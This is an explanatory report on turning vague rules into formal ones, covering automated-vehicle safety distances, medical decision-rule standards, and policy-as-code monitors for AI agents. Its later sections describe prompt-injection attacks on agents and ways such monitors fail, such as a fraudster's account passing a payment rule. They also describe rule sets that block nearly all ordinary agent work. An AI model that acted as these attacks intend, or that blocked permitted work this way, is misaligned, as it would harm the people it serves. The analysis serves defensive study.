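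The standard gives no value for β_max. Jack Weast, who chaired the working group and was a vice president at Mobileye, says in IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles* that regulators should choose the values, just as they choose speed limits. In early 2022, IEEE could find only two regulatory precedents. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². A UN regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The UN figure applies to the automated car's own braking, so it only weakly supports an assumption about other drivers.

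Without an official value, developers have to estimate one from data. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) applied the IEEE method to almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle ahead was about 2 m/s². This figure is accurate for the traffic recorded, but it doesn't show how hard drivers brake in an emergency, such as when a child runs into the road.

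Such a value would also make the formula invalid. With *B* = 2, *b* = 4 and both cars at 50 km/h, the result is negative, so the model returns a gap of zero. The proof no longer applies because the front car brakes less hard than the rear one. Calculating the motion directly gives a minimum gap of about two metres, which is still far too little behind a car that can brake at 8 m/s². A standard that names a parameter should probably also state the range in which a formula using it is valid.

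Published research does not settle the values either. In IEEE's companion review of 30 documents, top speeds for pedestrians crossing illegally at intersections range from 4.6 m/s to 12.4 m/s, which is close to the top speed of an Olympic sprinter.

In April 2025, IEEE published a guide, IEEE 3321, that describes ways to find and validate the values. An amendment to the standard, 2846a, adds lane changes and more types of road user, according to IEEE's record. IEEE (2026) dates the amendment's publication to May 2026, with the approved draft on sale first and the formal version due over the summer. Eight companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Uber, had a vote in the working group at that point. Neither document sets the values for all developers. IEEE also excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard's scope, so a car could use a well-chosen β_max and still hit a lorry that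 its sensors missed.

Although the standard sets no values, an auditor can use it to ask each company for its β_max and compare the answers. A payment standard could likewise require every monitor to have a declared limit on how long an approval stays valid, without fixing that limit at the mandate's one hour.

### German motorway law in temporal logic

RSS is not based on any country's traffic law. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues instead started from German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and a legal commentary. They restated each rule in precise prose that lawyers could check, then translated it into metric temporal logic, the family of logics that Dogwood's conditions are based on.

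In prose, the distance rule requires a car to stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to avoid a collision, even if one of them suddenly stops. If another vehicle cuts in, the car has three seconds to restore the distance. In simplified notation, with *o* for the other vehicle:

□ [same_lane(*o*) ∧ in_front(*o*) ∧ ¬◆₃ cut_in_begins(*o*) → safe_distance(*o*)]

The box and diamond work as in the fraud rule for withdrawals, but here the diamond covers the past three seconds. The formula is slightly weaker than the prose version because it places no requirements on the car during those three seconds. This rule alone would allow the car to accelerate towards the vehicle that has just cut in.

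The logic was the easier part. Maierhofer and colleagues also had to replace many ordinary words with numbers:

| Expression | Value chosen |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | Reaction time of 0.3 s; own braking 10 m/s², front vehicle's 10.5 m/s² |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| "Slightly" faster than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Abrupt braking | Harder than 2 m/s² |
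| Motorway wide enough for an emergency lane | At least 7 m |

With these values, two cars at 30 m/s need a gap of only about 11 metres, compared with 83 or 42 in the RSS example. The gap is smaller mainly because this version assumes both cars brake almost equally hard. An engineer could defend either set of numbers as an interpretation of "safe distance".

Maierhofer and colleagues tested the rules on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles driven by people. Of these vehicles, 62.9% always kept the safe distance, 77.9% obeyed the speed rule, and 94.9% avoided unnecessary braking. 36.6% obeyed every rule tested. Some rules were never broken, but only because nobody in the recordings made a U-turn or had to form an emergency lane.

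Most vehicles (63.4%) broke at least one rule. The violation rates for the separate rules add up to 65.3%, so at most about 2% of vehicles broke more than one. The recordings don't show whether most drivers break the law within a few seconds of ordinary driving or whether the formal rules are stricter than the law as police and courts apply it.

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a later paper by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, extended the work to junctions. It translated the stop sign into a requirement to stop less than a metre from the line and stand still for three seconds. The German text it cites requires drivers to stop and give way, and the researchers chose the three seconds themselves. About 90% of the recorded vehicles complied, but most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign. Many of those that did rolled through slowly, and some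 stopped on the line or just past it. The junction rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, signals from police officers and obstructed views, which a car would need to handle in almost any city.

### "Careful and competent" driving in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this phrase as the legal benchmark for human driving, so courts already know it. But "careful" and "competent" are open-textured terms that no sensor can measure.

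The Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must consider before authorising a vehicle. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft with ten principles. An automated vehicle should, for example, obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and adapt to the weather while keeping "safe margins". The draft does not give a safe margin in metres. The department reports that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and that workshop participants often found the phrase ambiguous. It chose to describe behaviours instead, partly because examiners can test them.

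It also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers, because there are too few automated vehicles on British roads to provide the data. Arithmetic from the RSS paper supports this decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident at one per million hours of human driving, or roughly 30 million miles. A system as dangerous as a human driver would still have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without a fatal accident. This objection applies to targets for outcomes, but an examiner can check a following distance on a single journey, so the lack of data is no reason to omit a required distance.

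### Should the highway code be machine-readable?

Supporters of a formal code expect it to make automated driving easier to check. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks. A vehicle could then work out whether it had broken a rule and why, and a tool could run several rules together to find conflicts. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is vague because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, whereas automated cars record the scene around them. They add that strict compliance need not slow traffic, since these cars react faster than people. A public code would also stop each company from translating the law differently.

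One objection is that a code with fixed numbers could fall behind as standards of care change. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves describe these standards as fluid norms that courts gradually clarify. Coverage is also incomplete. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules in the literature, and the junction rules show how much even later work leaves out. A car that obeyed every rule exactly might also surprise the people around it, who follow the rules but not strictly, as Certad and colleagues point out. One respondent to the British call for evidence feared that overcautious automated vehicles would provoke aggressive driving.

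The Department for Transport also wants to stay close to a planned UN regulation that uses nearly the same phrase, "competent and careful", and it worries that extra national requirements would delay deployment. A British code with its own numbers could cause such a delay.

These are good reasons not to replace the open standard with a code, but the car still needs numbers. It must use some following distance, and if the law doesn't set one, an engineer at the manufacturer will. A court may not judge that choice until after a crash. It is probably better to publish values for a few measurable quantities, revise them regularly, and keep "careful and competent" as the test for everything else. A manufacturer that used the official distance in thick fog could still fail that test.

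The British rules are still incomplete. The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the department plans a separate consultation on how authorisation will work. The UN regulation, if adopted, should come into force in early 2027. The lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had listed no vehicles as automated under the previous law, from 2018.

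### When a car cannot keep every rule

RSS avoids conflicts by never requiring a car to speed up, but a full highway code has no such safeguard. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane, its driver is standing beside it, and the centre line is solid. The car can squeeze past close to the driver, cross the line, or wait for a tow truck. The British draft lists obeying traffic law and minimising risk as separate principles and does not rank them.

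*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced a formal method for such cases. A rule is a function that gives each course the car could take a violation score, which is zero if the car follows the rule and rises with the severity of the violation. A rulebook is a set of these rules with a partial ranking, in which one rule can have priority over another, two rules can rank equally, or two rules can be incomparable.

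For the van, the scores might be:

| Option | Metres short of a 1.5 m gap to the person | Metres over the centre line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes how to compare options when every rule has a definite rank. The comparison starts with the most important rule that either option breaks, and the option with the lower score wins. If the scores are equal, the comparison moves to the next rank. With the rules ranked from left to right as in the table, squeezing past is ruled out first. Waiting then beats crossing the line however long the delay, so the car stands behind the van for half an hour.

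Ranking the delay rule above the centre-line rule lets the car pass, but the car would then also cross a solid line to save one second. A better solution is to give the two rules equal rank and an exchange rate, such as one metre over the line for 60 seconds of delay. The car would cross to avoid the half-hour wait but not to avoid a 20-second wait, and the person's safety would still take strict priority over both rules. If the rulebook left the two rules incomparable, neither option would rank as better and the car would need some other way to choose.

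Choosing how to score a violation also takes judgment. The 2019 paper gives the example of a speed rule that counts only the time spent above the limit. Under that rule, driving 60 km/h over the limit for two seconds scores better than driving 1 km/h over it for a minute. A score that includes how far the vehicle exceeds the limit can reverse that order.

XACML's combining algorithms and Cedar's fixed precedence have no such scores, because they only need to permit or refuse an action. That is enough for the payment mandate, but scores become useful when every option breaks some rule, as could happen to an agent controlling a valve in a chemical plant.

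A rulebook can also separate what many countries share from what is local. The 2021 paper describes a base ranking of priorities that are often similar across jurisdictions. Each authority can add its own rules and priorities to this base, so Britain could publish its additions without writing a complete formal highway code.

The original method assumes that the car can predict the result of each option. But a car crossing the centre line near a bend cannot predict whether a motorcycle is coming. If the car ranked options by expected violations, even a tiny extra chance of a collision would outweigh any delay, and it might never pass a broken-down van. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend the method to uncertain outcomes. Someone still has to decide how much collision risk is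 acceptable to pass the van.

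## Arden Syntax, a medical standard for shareable decision rules

Hospitals created Arden Syntax around 1990 to exchange decision rules, although each hospital stored its patients' data under its own names. The language standardised the logic of a rule but not the names of the facts it uses.

### Why hospitals wanted to exchange rules

By 1989 a few American hospitals had computers that warned doctors about problems such as a drug order that conflicted with a laboratory result. LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City had built about 5,000 logic modules in 17 years, and the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis had covered about 1,400 decisions in 16. Even so, no hospital was likely to write every useful rule by itself. Clayton, Pryor and colleagues point out in *Issues and Structures for Sharing Medical Knowledge among Decision-Making Systems* that these systems had much in common, but each used a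 different syntax.

In June 1989, eighteen people from ten institutions met at Arden Homestead, a Columbia University conference centre. They decided to start with rules that make a single decision and are useful on their own, such as a warning that a patient's poor kidney function rules out a drug. Diagnostic systems are harder to share in pieces. If one module consistently scores the common cold too high, the whole system will diagnose a cold in every patient.

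Pryor and Hripcsak (1993), in *The arden syntax for medical logic modules*, explain why the group designed a new language. General programming languages could express the logic but had no standard way to handle time or query a patient database. SQL, the usual language for database queries, lacked an if-then statement. The hospitals' own rule languages worked only with their own databases, and the group did not want to tie a public standard to one vendor.

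The standards body ASTM published the first version of Arden Syntax in April 1992. HL7 (Health Level Seven), which sets standards for exchanging health data, published the later versions and still maintains the language. HL7's *Arden Syntax* lists notices of a reaffirmed version in 2019 and an implementation guide in 2020.

### One module, slot by slot

A Medical Logic Module is a text file with enough logic for one decision. Its parts are called slots. The following example uses an imaginary drug and imaginary limits, and leaves out several required slots:

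```
maintenance:
  title: Dose of drug X in poor kidney function;;
  specialist: ;;
  validation: testing;;
knowledge:
  data:
    dose_order := event {order for drug X};
    daily_dose := read last {daily dose of drug X};
    filtration := read last {kidney filtration rate}
      where it occurred within the past 1 week;;
  evoke: dose_order;;
  logic:
    if filtration < 30 and daily_dose > 500 then
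      conclude true;
    endif;;
  action:
    write "Kidney function is low. Check the dose.";;
end:
```

The data slot gives short names to the facts the module needs. The evoke slot names the event that starts the module, here an order for the drug. The logic slot tests the facts and concludes true or false, and the action slot runs only if the conclusion is true. This module warns the doctor but doesn't cancel the order. The people at Arden Homestead assumed that a human would always take final responsibility for treatment.

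| Daily dose ordered | Latest filtration rate in the past week | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 600 mg | 25 ml/min | Warning |
| 600 mg | 60 ml/min | No warning |
| 600 mg | No test | No warning |

In the last row, *filtration* is null, so the condition is also null. Arden runs the "then" part of a rule only if the condition is true, so a missing test result prevents the warning, much as a missing freezing-order status can disable a prohibition in Rego or Cedar. HL7's *The Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems* (2011) recommends checking first whether the value is present. One of HL7's sample modules does this and suggests a new blood test when it finds no recent result.

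The maintenance slots assign responsibility for a borrowed rule. The specialist slot names the person who checked and installed the module at a particular hospital, and it must be blank when the module moves to another one. A hospital should not send out a module with the status "production", because only the recipient's specialist may approve it for clinical use there. Clayton and colleagues report that one reason for making the recipient responsible was that a doctor who shared a rule widely could otherwise be sued by patients at many hospitals. A company that imports a payment rule could use the same specialist and status fields.

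### The curly braces problem

The text in curly braces is the hospital's own query. HL7's only restriction is that it may not contain further curly braces. In a sample module that looks for high calcium, the braces contain the codes 06210519 and 06210669, which another hospital's database would probably not recognise.

Pryor and Hripcsak explain that hospitals' vocabularies and databases varied too much for the designers to attempt a single query syntax. A hospital that borrows a module therefore has to rewrite the queries by hand, which developers call the curly braces problem.

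A wrong translation may not cause an error message. Suppose the original query returns the total daily dose, but the borrowing hospital's database stores the size of a single dose. A patient who takes 200 mg three times a day gets 600 mg daily, but the query returns 200, so the module gives no warning, even though its logic is the same at both hospitals. Clayton and colleagues explain that such a fault is hard to find because staff can check each warning against the patient's chart, but have no list of the patients who should have had a warning and didn't.

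At the Arden Homestead meeting, people who had already tried to share medical knowledge said that agreed terms had to come first. They gave the example of "chest pain", which can mean a crushing pain that rest relieves or a sharp pain that coughing makes worse. These call for different diagnoses and treatment, so a rule cannot safely handle them as one symptom. HL7 later listed vocabularies, maintenance, regional differences, liability, royalties and syntax among the obstacles to sharing, but its standard dealt directly only with syntax.

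### How far hospitals shared their rules

According to Pryor and Hripcsak, 17 institutions were adopting Arden Syntax by 1993, and early studies of sharing were promising. The number of adopters doesn't measure how much they shared rules, because a hospital can write its own rules in the language without borrowing any.

Two later sources suggest that exchanging rules remained difficult. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments*, from 2012, describes a healthcare organisation with 2,300 medication rules in a single system. Other parts of the organisation could probably have used them, but only by copying them manually. Most of the organisation's rules used local dictionaries and non-standard formats, so this case shows the problems of having no common language more than a failure of Arden. More direct evidence comes from Medexter, which sells Arden software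 and acknowledges in *AMIA 2022 Annual Symposium, Washington, D.C* that moving a module to another site still requires local changes, thirty years after the first version of the standard.

### Clinical Quality Language and FHIR

Two HL7 standards now address the problem. Clinical Quality Language (CQL) expresses the logic, and Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) defines the records. FHIR's standard record types, such as *Observation* for test results and *MedicationRequest* for prescriptions, have named fields. Separate code systems supply the terms. LOINC has codes for laboratory tests, ATC has codes for drugs, and SNOMED CT gives each clinical concept its own number, as *Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, Clinical Quality Language, and Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine* explains.

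In simplified CQL, a test for low kidney function in the past week would be:

```
define "Low kidney function":
  exists ([Observation: "Kidney filtration rate"] O
    where O.value < 30 'mL/min'
      and O.effective 7 days or less before Now())
```

The name in quotation marks stands for a LOINC code that the author declares earlier in the file. Any hospital that stores its results in FHIR with that code can run the test without rewriting a query. The value also includes its unit, which an Arden query gives only in a comment.

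CQL alone does not provide this vocabulary. *A configurable method for clinical quality measurement through electronic health records* explains that CQL covers the logic and leaves the data model to one of several other specifications. Two hospitals that use CQL with different data models would still have to translate each other's rules.

A common data model greatly reduces the number of translations. Suppose ten hospitals share 200 Arden modules. Without a common model, staff have to adapt each module's queries for nine other hospitals, which makes 1,800 adaptations. With one, each hospital maps its database once, so there are ten mappings however many modules they share. However, *Trends and opportunities in computable clinical phenotyping*, a review of software that selects patients by medical criteria, warns that converting existing records may take considerable effort, especially when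 the facts are in free text. A mapping also cannot restore detail that nobody recorded, so if a nurse wrote only "chest pain", coding it in SNOMED CT will not make it more specific.

Arden itself has adopted the same solution. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *HL7 Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems Edition 3.0* lists FHIR support as the main change in that version.

### Studies of portability

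In *Toward cross‐platform electronic health record‐driven phenotyping using Clinical Quality Language*, Brandt, Kiefer and colleagues (2020) turned to CQL because existing methods of selecting patients were manual, error-prone and tied to one platform. An English team reports in *Phenotype execution and modeling architecture to support disease surveillance* that it will move its definitions to CQL because its previous format made clinical logic harder to express. These are good reasons to choose CQL, but they do not show that a finished rule will work elsewhere.

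In *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language*, Chen, Pei and colleagues (2026) wrote CQL versions of 39 national indicators, such as how often a patient's prescriptions from different hospitals overlap. All 39 gave the expected results on synthetic patients. The researchers had enough real data to test 20 of them, on 88 patients from two campuses of one hospital group. A separate Python program calculated the same totals for all 20.

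The agreement shows that both programs applied the same definitions, but these differed slightly from the official ones because Chen and colleagues had changed some denominators, widened some drug classes and left out some exclusions. They have not yet run the rules on a second CQL engine or an outside system. The rules also contain a local code, much like those in Arden's braces. The rules detect injections and antibiotics from the eighth digit of Taiwan's national order code, so a hospital in another country would have to rewrite that test.

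Two smaller findings matter for safety rules. The researchers could match 1,570 of the 1,597 medication records to an ATC code, and a rule about a class of drugs would miss the other 27. An invisible marker at the start of some source files also caused the compiler to report success while producing no output, and the only sign was the missing output file. If one of the source files had held a safety rule, the hospital would have run without it. The researchers now make the build fail when this happens.

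### CQL and language models

Standard CQL can test only coded data, but doctors record many facts in free text. *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026) describes a modified CQL engine that uses a language model to check conditions that depend on free text. For example, if a rule depends on whether the notes document a heart attack, the software turns that condition into a plain question. The model extracts the relevant facts from the notes and answers yes or no, and the engine evaluates the rest of the rule as usual.

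On 100 questions about hospital notes, half with the answer "yes", Phi-3-Mini was right 72 times and the larger Llama 3.1 8B 93 times. Both models are small, and stronger ones would presumably do better. A more basic limitation is that the model cannot answer "unknown". In the test, the correct answer was "no" if the notes didn't mention the condition. This is reasonable for "Do the notes document a heart attack?", but a rule must not conclude that a patient has no allergies just because the notes don't mention any. Eapen and colleagues suggest that future versions pass uncertain answers to a person.

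AI can also write the rules. Writing CQL by hand is expensive, and one earlier project needed medical experts to help write 296 rules. *PathWISE* (2026) uses AI agents to produce CQL from clinical flowcharts. Both systems use AI to write or evaluate rules about patients, not to restrict what an AI agent may prescribe.

### Two tools with a "transfer" action

For clause 1 of the payment mandate, which allows payments only to suppliers on the approved register, "transfer" can be as ambiguous as "chest pain". Suppose the company's agent uses payment tools from two firms:

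| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| *payee* | A supplier number, which the tool uses to find the account | A supplier number, which the tool only prints on the statement; the account is in another field |
| *amount* | Whole euros | Cents |
| *transfer* | Sends the money | Creates a draft, which a second action, *release*, sends |

A rule that checks *payee* against the register works with firm A's tool. With firm B's tool, the agent could enter a registered supplier's number and a fraudster's account, and the rule would allow it. Checking the account as well would fix this, unless the agent can edit the draft before calling *release*, an action that the rule doesn't cover.

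Each tool has a manifest, a machine-readable list of its actions and fields. Software can generate a schema from the manifest, as it does for Dogwood, and use the schema to catch a misspelled field or a number where text belongs. But both firms' manifests would describe *payee* as text and *amount* as a whole number, so the faulty rule would pass both checks. The difference in meaning would appear only in the tools' written descriptions, if at all. A generated schema contains one firm's local choices, as do the queries in Arden's braces.

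A shared vocabulary would instead define "receiving account" as the account the money reaches, and "transfer" as the step that sends it. Each firm would map its own fields and actions to these terms, perhaps through one of the standard formats for agent actions proposed in 2026. The company should still test each mapping with sample calls, including one that pairs a registered supplier's number with an unknown account.

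## Turning written policies into formal rules with language models

Even with a shared vocabulary, someone has to turn an organisation's written policy into rules. Language models can now draft such rules within minutes, but most policies contain some sentences that no monitor could apply. It makes sense to separate those out before giving the policy to a model.

### Deciding where each requirement belongs

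*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) describes a conversion method in which the policy writer first rewrites each requirement as a record with seven fields: who acts, the type of action, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence to keep, and the person responsible. For clause 1 of the payment mandate, the condition would be "the account is on the register" and the decision "allow or deny".

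The author then asks six questions:

- Does the control have to act before the harm occurs?
- Can the monitor observe the necessary facts in advance?
- Is the rule crisp?
- Can a machine apply it with little social or ethical judgment?
- Would a mistake be hard to undo?
- Will the log show clearly what happened?

A requirement with mostly "yes" answers suits a run-time check. Others belong in the system's design, which includes the choice of tools the agent can reach, or in assurance, which covers audits and reviews. Unclear or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

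Koch's example is a purchasing agent. A rule that purchases above 5,000 euros need approval suits a run-time check, but "supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" does not. Koch assigns that requirement to design, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. The payment mandate might divide like this:

| Clause | Main place | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register | Run time | Design: no other payment tool within the agent's reach |
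| 2. Daily limit | Run time | Design: a trusted clock and a shared total |
| 3. Approval | Run time | A person who approves |
| 4. Provenance | Run time | Design: labels that stay with the data |
| 5. Reporting | Run time | Assurance: checks that reports arrive |
| 6. Waiver and freezing order | Run time | A person who decides what counts as an emergency |
| 7. Missing fact or monitor | Run time for the fact, design for the monitor | Assurance: practice outages |
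| 8. Legitimate purpose | A person | Assurance: audits of past payments |

The six questions lead to conflicting answers for clause 8. A payment is hard to undo, so the check should happen before the payment, but the rule depends on judgment. Koch doesn't weight the questions, and nobody has yet tested whether two teams would sort the same policy the same way.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a policy ordinary program code can enforce. They examined policies for a customer-service agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records agent. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%), and all but five of those needed only simple checks. The share was lower for the medical-records agent, at 34 of 57 (60%). Most of the remaining requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation or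 common sense.

Often there is no precise rule to translate. Hong and colleagues found that, of 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents, 49 gave the agent no safety or security requirements and another 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe".

### From agent instructions to Cedar

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used the same medical policy to test automatic translation into Cedar. It has 88 rules, which language models had drafted, partly from a hazard analysis. The translation has four steps:

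1. A program builds a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, drafts rules from the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy.
3. A strict checker, made of Cedar's own tools, looks for syntax errors, fields missing from the schema, rules that can never have an effect, and conflicts. The model gets the errors back and can retry up to three times.
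4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acts as a judge. It compares the draft's meaning with the original text and sends comments to the first model.

Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of medical-records agents and counted how many Cedar blocked. Some agents used plain web requests, others used typed tools, and others used typed tools plus the checks that Hong's team had written by hand for 23 of the rules. For a fair comparison, Mondl and colleagues also had a model translate further checks from that team's code. Cedar can block only tool calls, so the table covers runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

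| Agent's tools | Ordinary tasks blocked | Adversarial tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Plain web requests | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| Typed tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| Typed tools with handwritten checks | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

The paper treats a higher block rate as better and attributes it to wider coverage of the policy. But the rules blocked 253 of 259 ordinary runs that tried to change a record, and a single rule refusing every change would have blocked all 259. Some of these refusals may be correct, because the two rules that fired most often require the user's confirmation before any change, and the recordings apparently lacked it. Recordings cannot show whether a live agent would have asked for confirmation and continued, as it might have.

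Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off protections that get in the way, but they did not measure whether agents could still do their work. Hong and colleagues ran live agents with their handwritten checks, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

### Mistakes that pass the strict checker

The published Cedar rules contain several problems that a syntax or type check would not catch. For example, two rules test for the user's confirmation in opposite ways. In shortened form:

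```
// Rule 2.4: refuse the change when
context has session &&
context.session.pending_write_confirmed == false

// Rule 5.1: refuse the change unless
context has session &&
context.session.pending_write_confirmed == true
```

If the session data is missing, rule 2.4 doesn't apply, but rule 5.1 still blocks the change. Both rules are valid Cedar. The rule that restricts each session to one patient has the same form as rule 2.4, so without session data an agent could read a second patient's records. The rule set also begins by permitting everything, so it allows any tool that no rule mentions. A payment mandate that has to fail closed would need to deny by default.

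The translation also adds a limit found in neither the policy nor the handwritten code. Under the policy, the agent should retrieve only what it needs, but the Cedar version forbids queries for more than 50 records. An agent may therefore fetch up to 50 records it doesn't need, but can't run a larger query even when it needs every record.

Other rules depend on facts that a program finds by matching words. The program records that the user asked for urgency if a message contains a term such as "rush", "urgent" or "high priority". Unless the matching handles negation, "this is not urgent" would also count as a request for urgency. The type check would not catch this error, because it confirms only that the result is either true or false.

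Two rules also combine badly. One blocks orders with urgent priorities, such as "stat" (immediately), unless the user asked for urgency. The other, from the handwritten code, blocks every priority except "stat". Together they allow a stated priority only if it is "stat" and the user asked for urgency, so an order marked "routine" never passes. The checker finds no contradiction because urgent orders can still pass. Cedar's analysis tools could show which orders pass, but someone would have to notice that the result is wrong.

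Finally, four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they concern matters such as how the agent presents itself. Leaving them out is consistent with Koch's method, and the files document the omission. However, a hospital that sees only "all checks passed" might assume that the rules cover the whole policy.

### How far translators agree

Another translator might have chosen a limit of 20 records, or no limit. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into defeasible logic, the kind of logic that LegalRuleML is designed to record. The coders agreed on very little until they had settled on a common list of terms.

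| | Same terms, exactly | Same terms, by meaning | Same rules, exactly | Same rules, by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0–10% | About 50% | 0% | 3% |
| With a common list of terms | 30–56% | 85% | 10–30% | 26–53% |

This supports the case for shared vocabularies, but even with one, the coders matched on only about half of the rules at best. Three coders are a small sample, and they worked on different sections of the Act in the second phase. The figures also don't measure how often the coders' rules would decide a case differently, since rules that look different can still give the same answers.

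In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models each translate ten provisions of EU law into a tree of conditions that ends in yes or no. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched conditions that meant the same thing in different trees, and a solver searched for facts on which two trees gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, only about half were logically equivalent. Pairs that shared more of their structure did not agree noticeably more often.

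Claude Opus 4.6 then turned some of the disagreements into short cases that a lawyer could judge. One case concerned a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police. The system was illegal under four models' versions of the EU's AI Act and legal under four other models' versions. The versions differed on whether an exception for law enforcement applies only to lawfully acquired data, and the European Commission and civil-society groups also disagree about this. In another case, the versions differed because one model had mistakenly written "and" where the law means "or".

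A company could use the same method on its own policy. If several models translated clause 3 of the mandate, the solver might expose the ambiguity in "requester", which the company could then resolve. But the method can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every model identified suppliers by name rather than account number, the solver would find no disagreement, and a fraudster's account could still pass.

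### Leaving the rule in prose

A company can have a language model apply a rule's original wording instead of translating the rule into logic. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) built a system that extracts rules from an application's design documents and adds examples of what to allow and block. After security engineers review the result, it becomes the prompt for a classifier, a separate model that labels each input and output. For example, the classifier for a human-resources assistant should allow "Update my address on Workday" but block a message that contains the address itself.

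Using a classifier preserves the policy's vague words without inventing a threshold for them. But no tool can prove what the classifier will allow, so it lacks the guarantees that formal rules are meant to provide. The text it judges may also contain an attacker's instructions.

GPT-4o correctly classified 73% of 100 test inputs for the human-resources assistant and 70% of 100 for a security application. These figures do not distinguish harmful messages that it missed from harmless ones that it blocked. Extracting rules from the documents was harder. The best model, o1, found 53% of the rules that engineers had identified in the human-resources documents and 19% of those in the security documents. Current models would presumably do better. Kholkar and Ahuja present the classifier as a first line of defence that refers doubtful cases to people, which seems reasonable, but an error rate near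 30% is far too high for a system that releases payments.

### Sapien: a new rule for every task

A fixed policy for a general assistant has to be broad, because sending money is right for one request and theft for another. Sapien, a system mainly from Google, therefore writes a new rule for each task. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, express these rules as patterns of permitted tool calls. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the pattern would look roughly like this:

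```
list_invoices@inv .
pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(on_invoice))
```

The dot means "then", and *@inv* stores the result of the first call. The function *on_invoice*, which the model also writes, checks the amount against the stored invoices. The agent therefore can't pay another vendor, make up an amount, or pay before it reads the invoices. Other symbols allow a choice between calls, repetition, or two subtasks in any order.

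Sapien works in two stages:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model writes the pattern from the user's request and the tools' documentation. It reads no emails or web pages, so an attacker's text cannot reach it.
2. During the task, the engine tracks every position in the pattern that fits the calls so far. It refuses a call that none of these positions permits, and returns the reason to the agent.

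For some requests, such as "Do the tasks on my to-do list", the steps aren't known until the agent reads the list. The pattern for such a request contains a gap that the model fills after the agent has read the list, so anyone who can edit the list can influence the rule. The pattern can also call a model to answer yes-or-no questions that code cannot decide, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

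Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a simpler system that lists the permitted tools for each task. They assumed an attacker fully controlled the agent and could fool every model that read untrusted text. They then asked whether the rule would allow any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. FORGE's developers tested their system on AgentDojo, which has mostly short tasks, while Toolathlon has longer ones with more tools.

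| Test | Attacks | Ruled out by tool list | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 23–35% | 62–85% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, one model | 212 | 32% | 65% |

These figures are not comparable with FORGE's much lower attack rates, because FORGE's attackers first had to fool the agent. Sapien did worse on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs. One attack aimed to change a candidate's rejection into "strong hire" in a summary the agent was supposed to write. Most of the attacks that remained possible depended, like this one, on the meaning of a text. Others exploited loose rules. One such rule specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but didn't restrict the new recipient, which would be enough to allow theft from a company's account.

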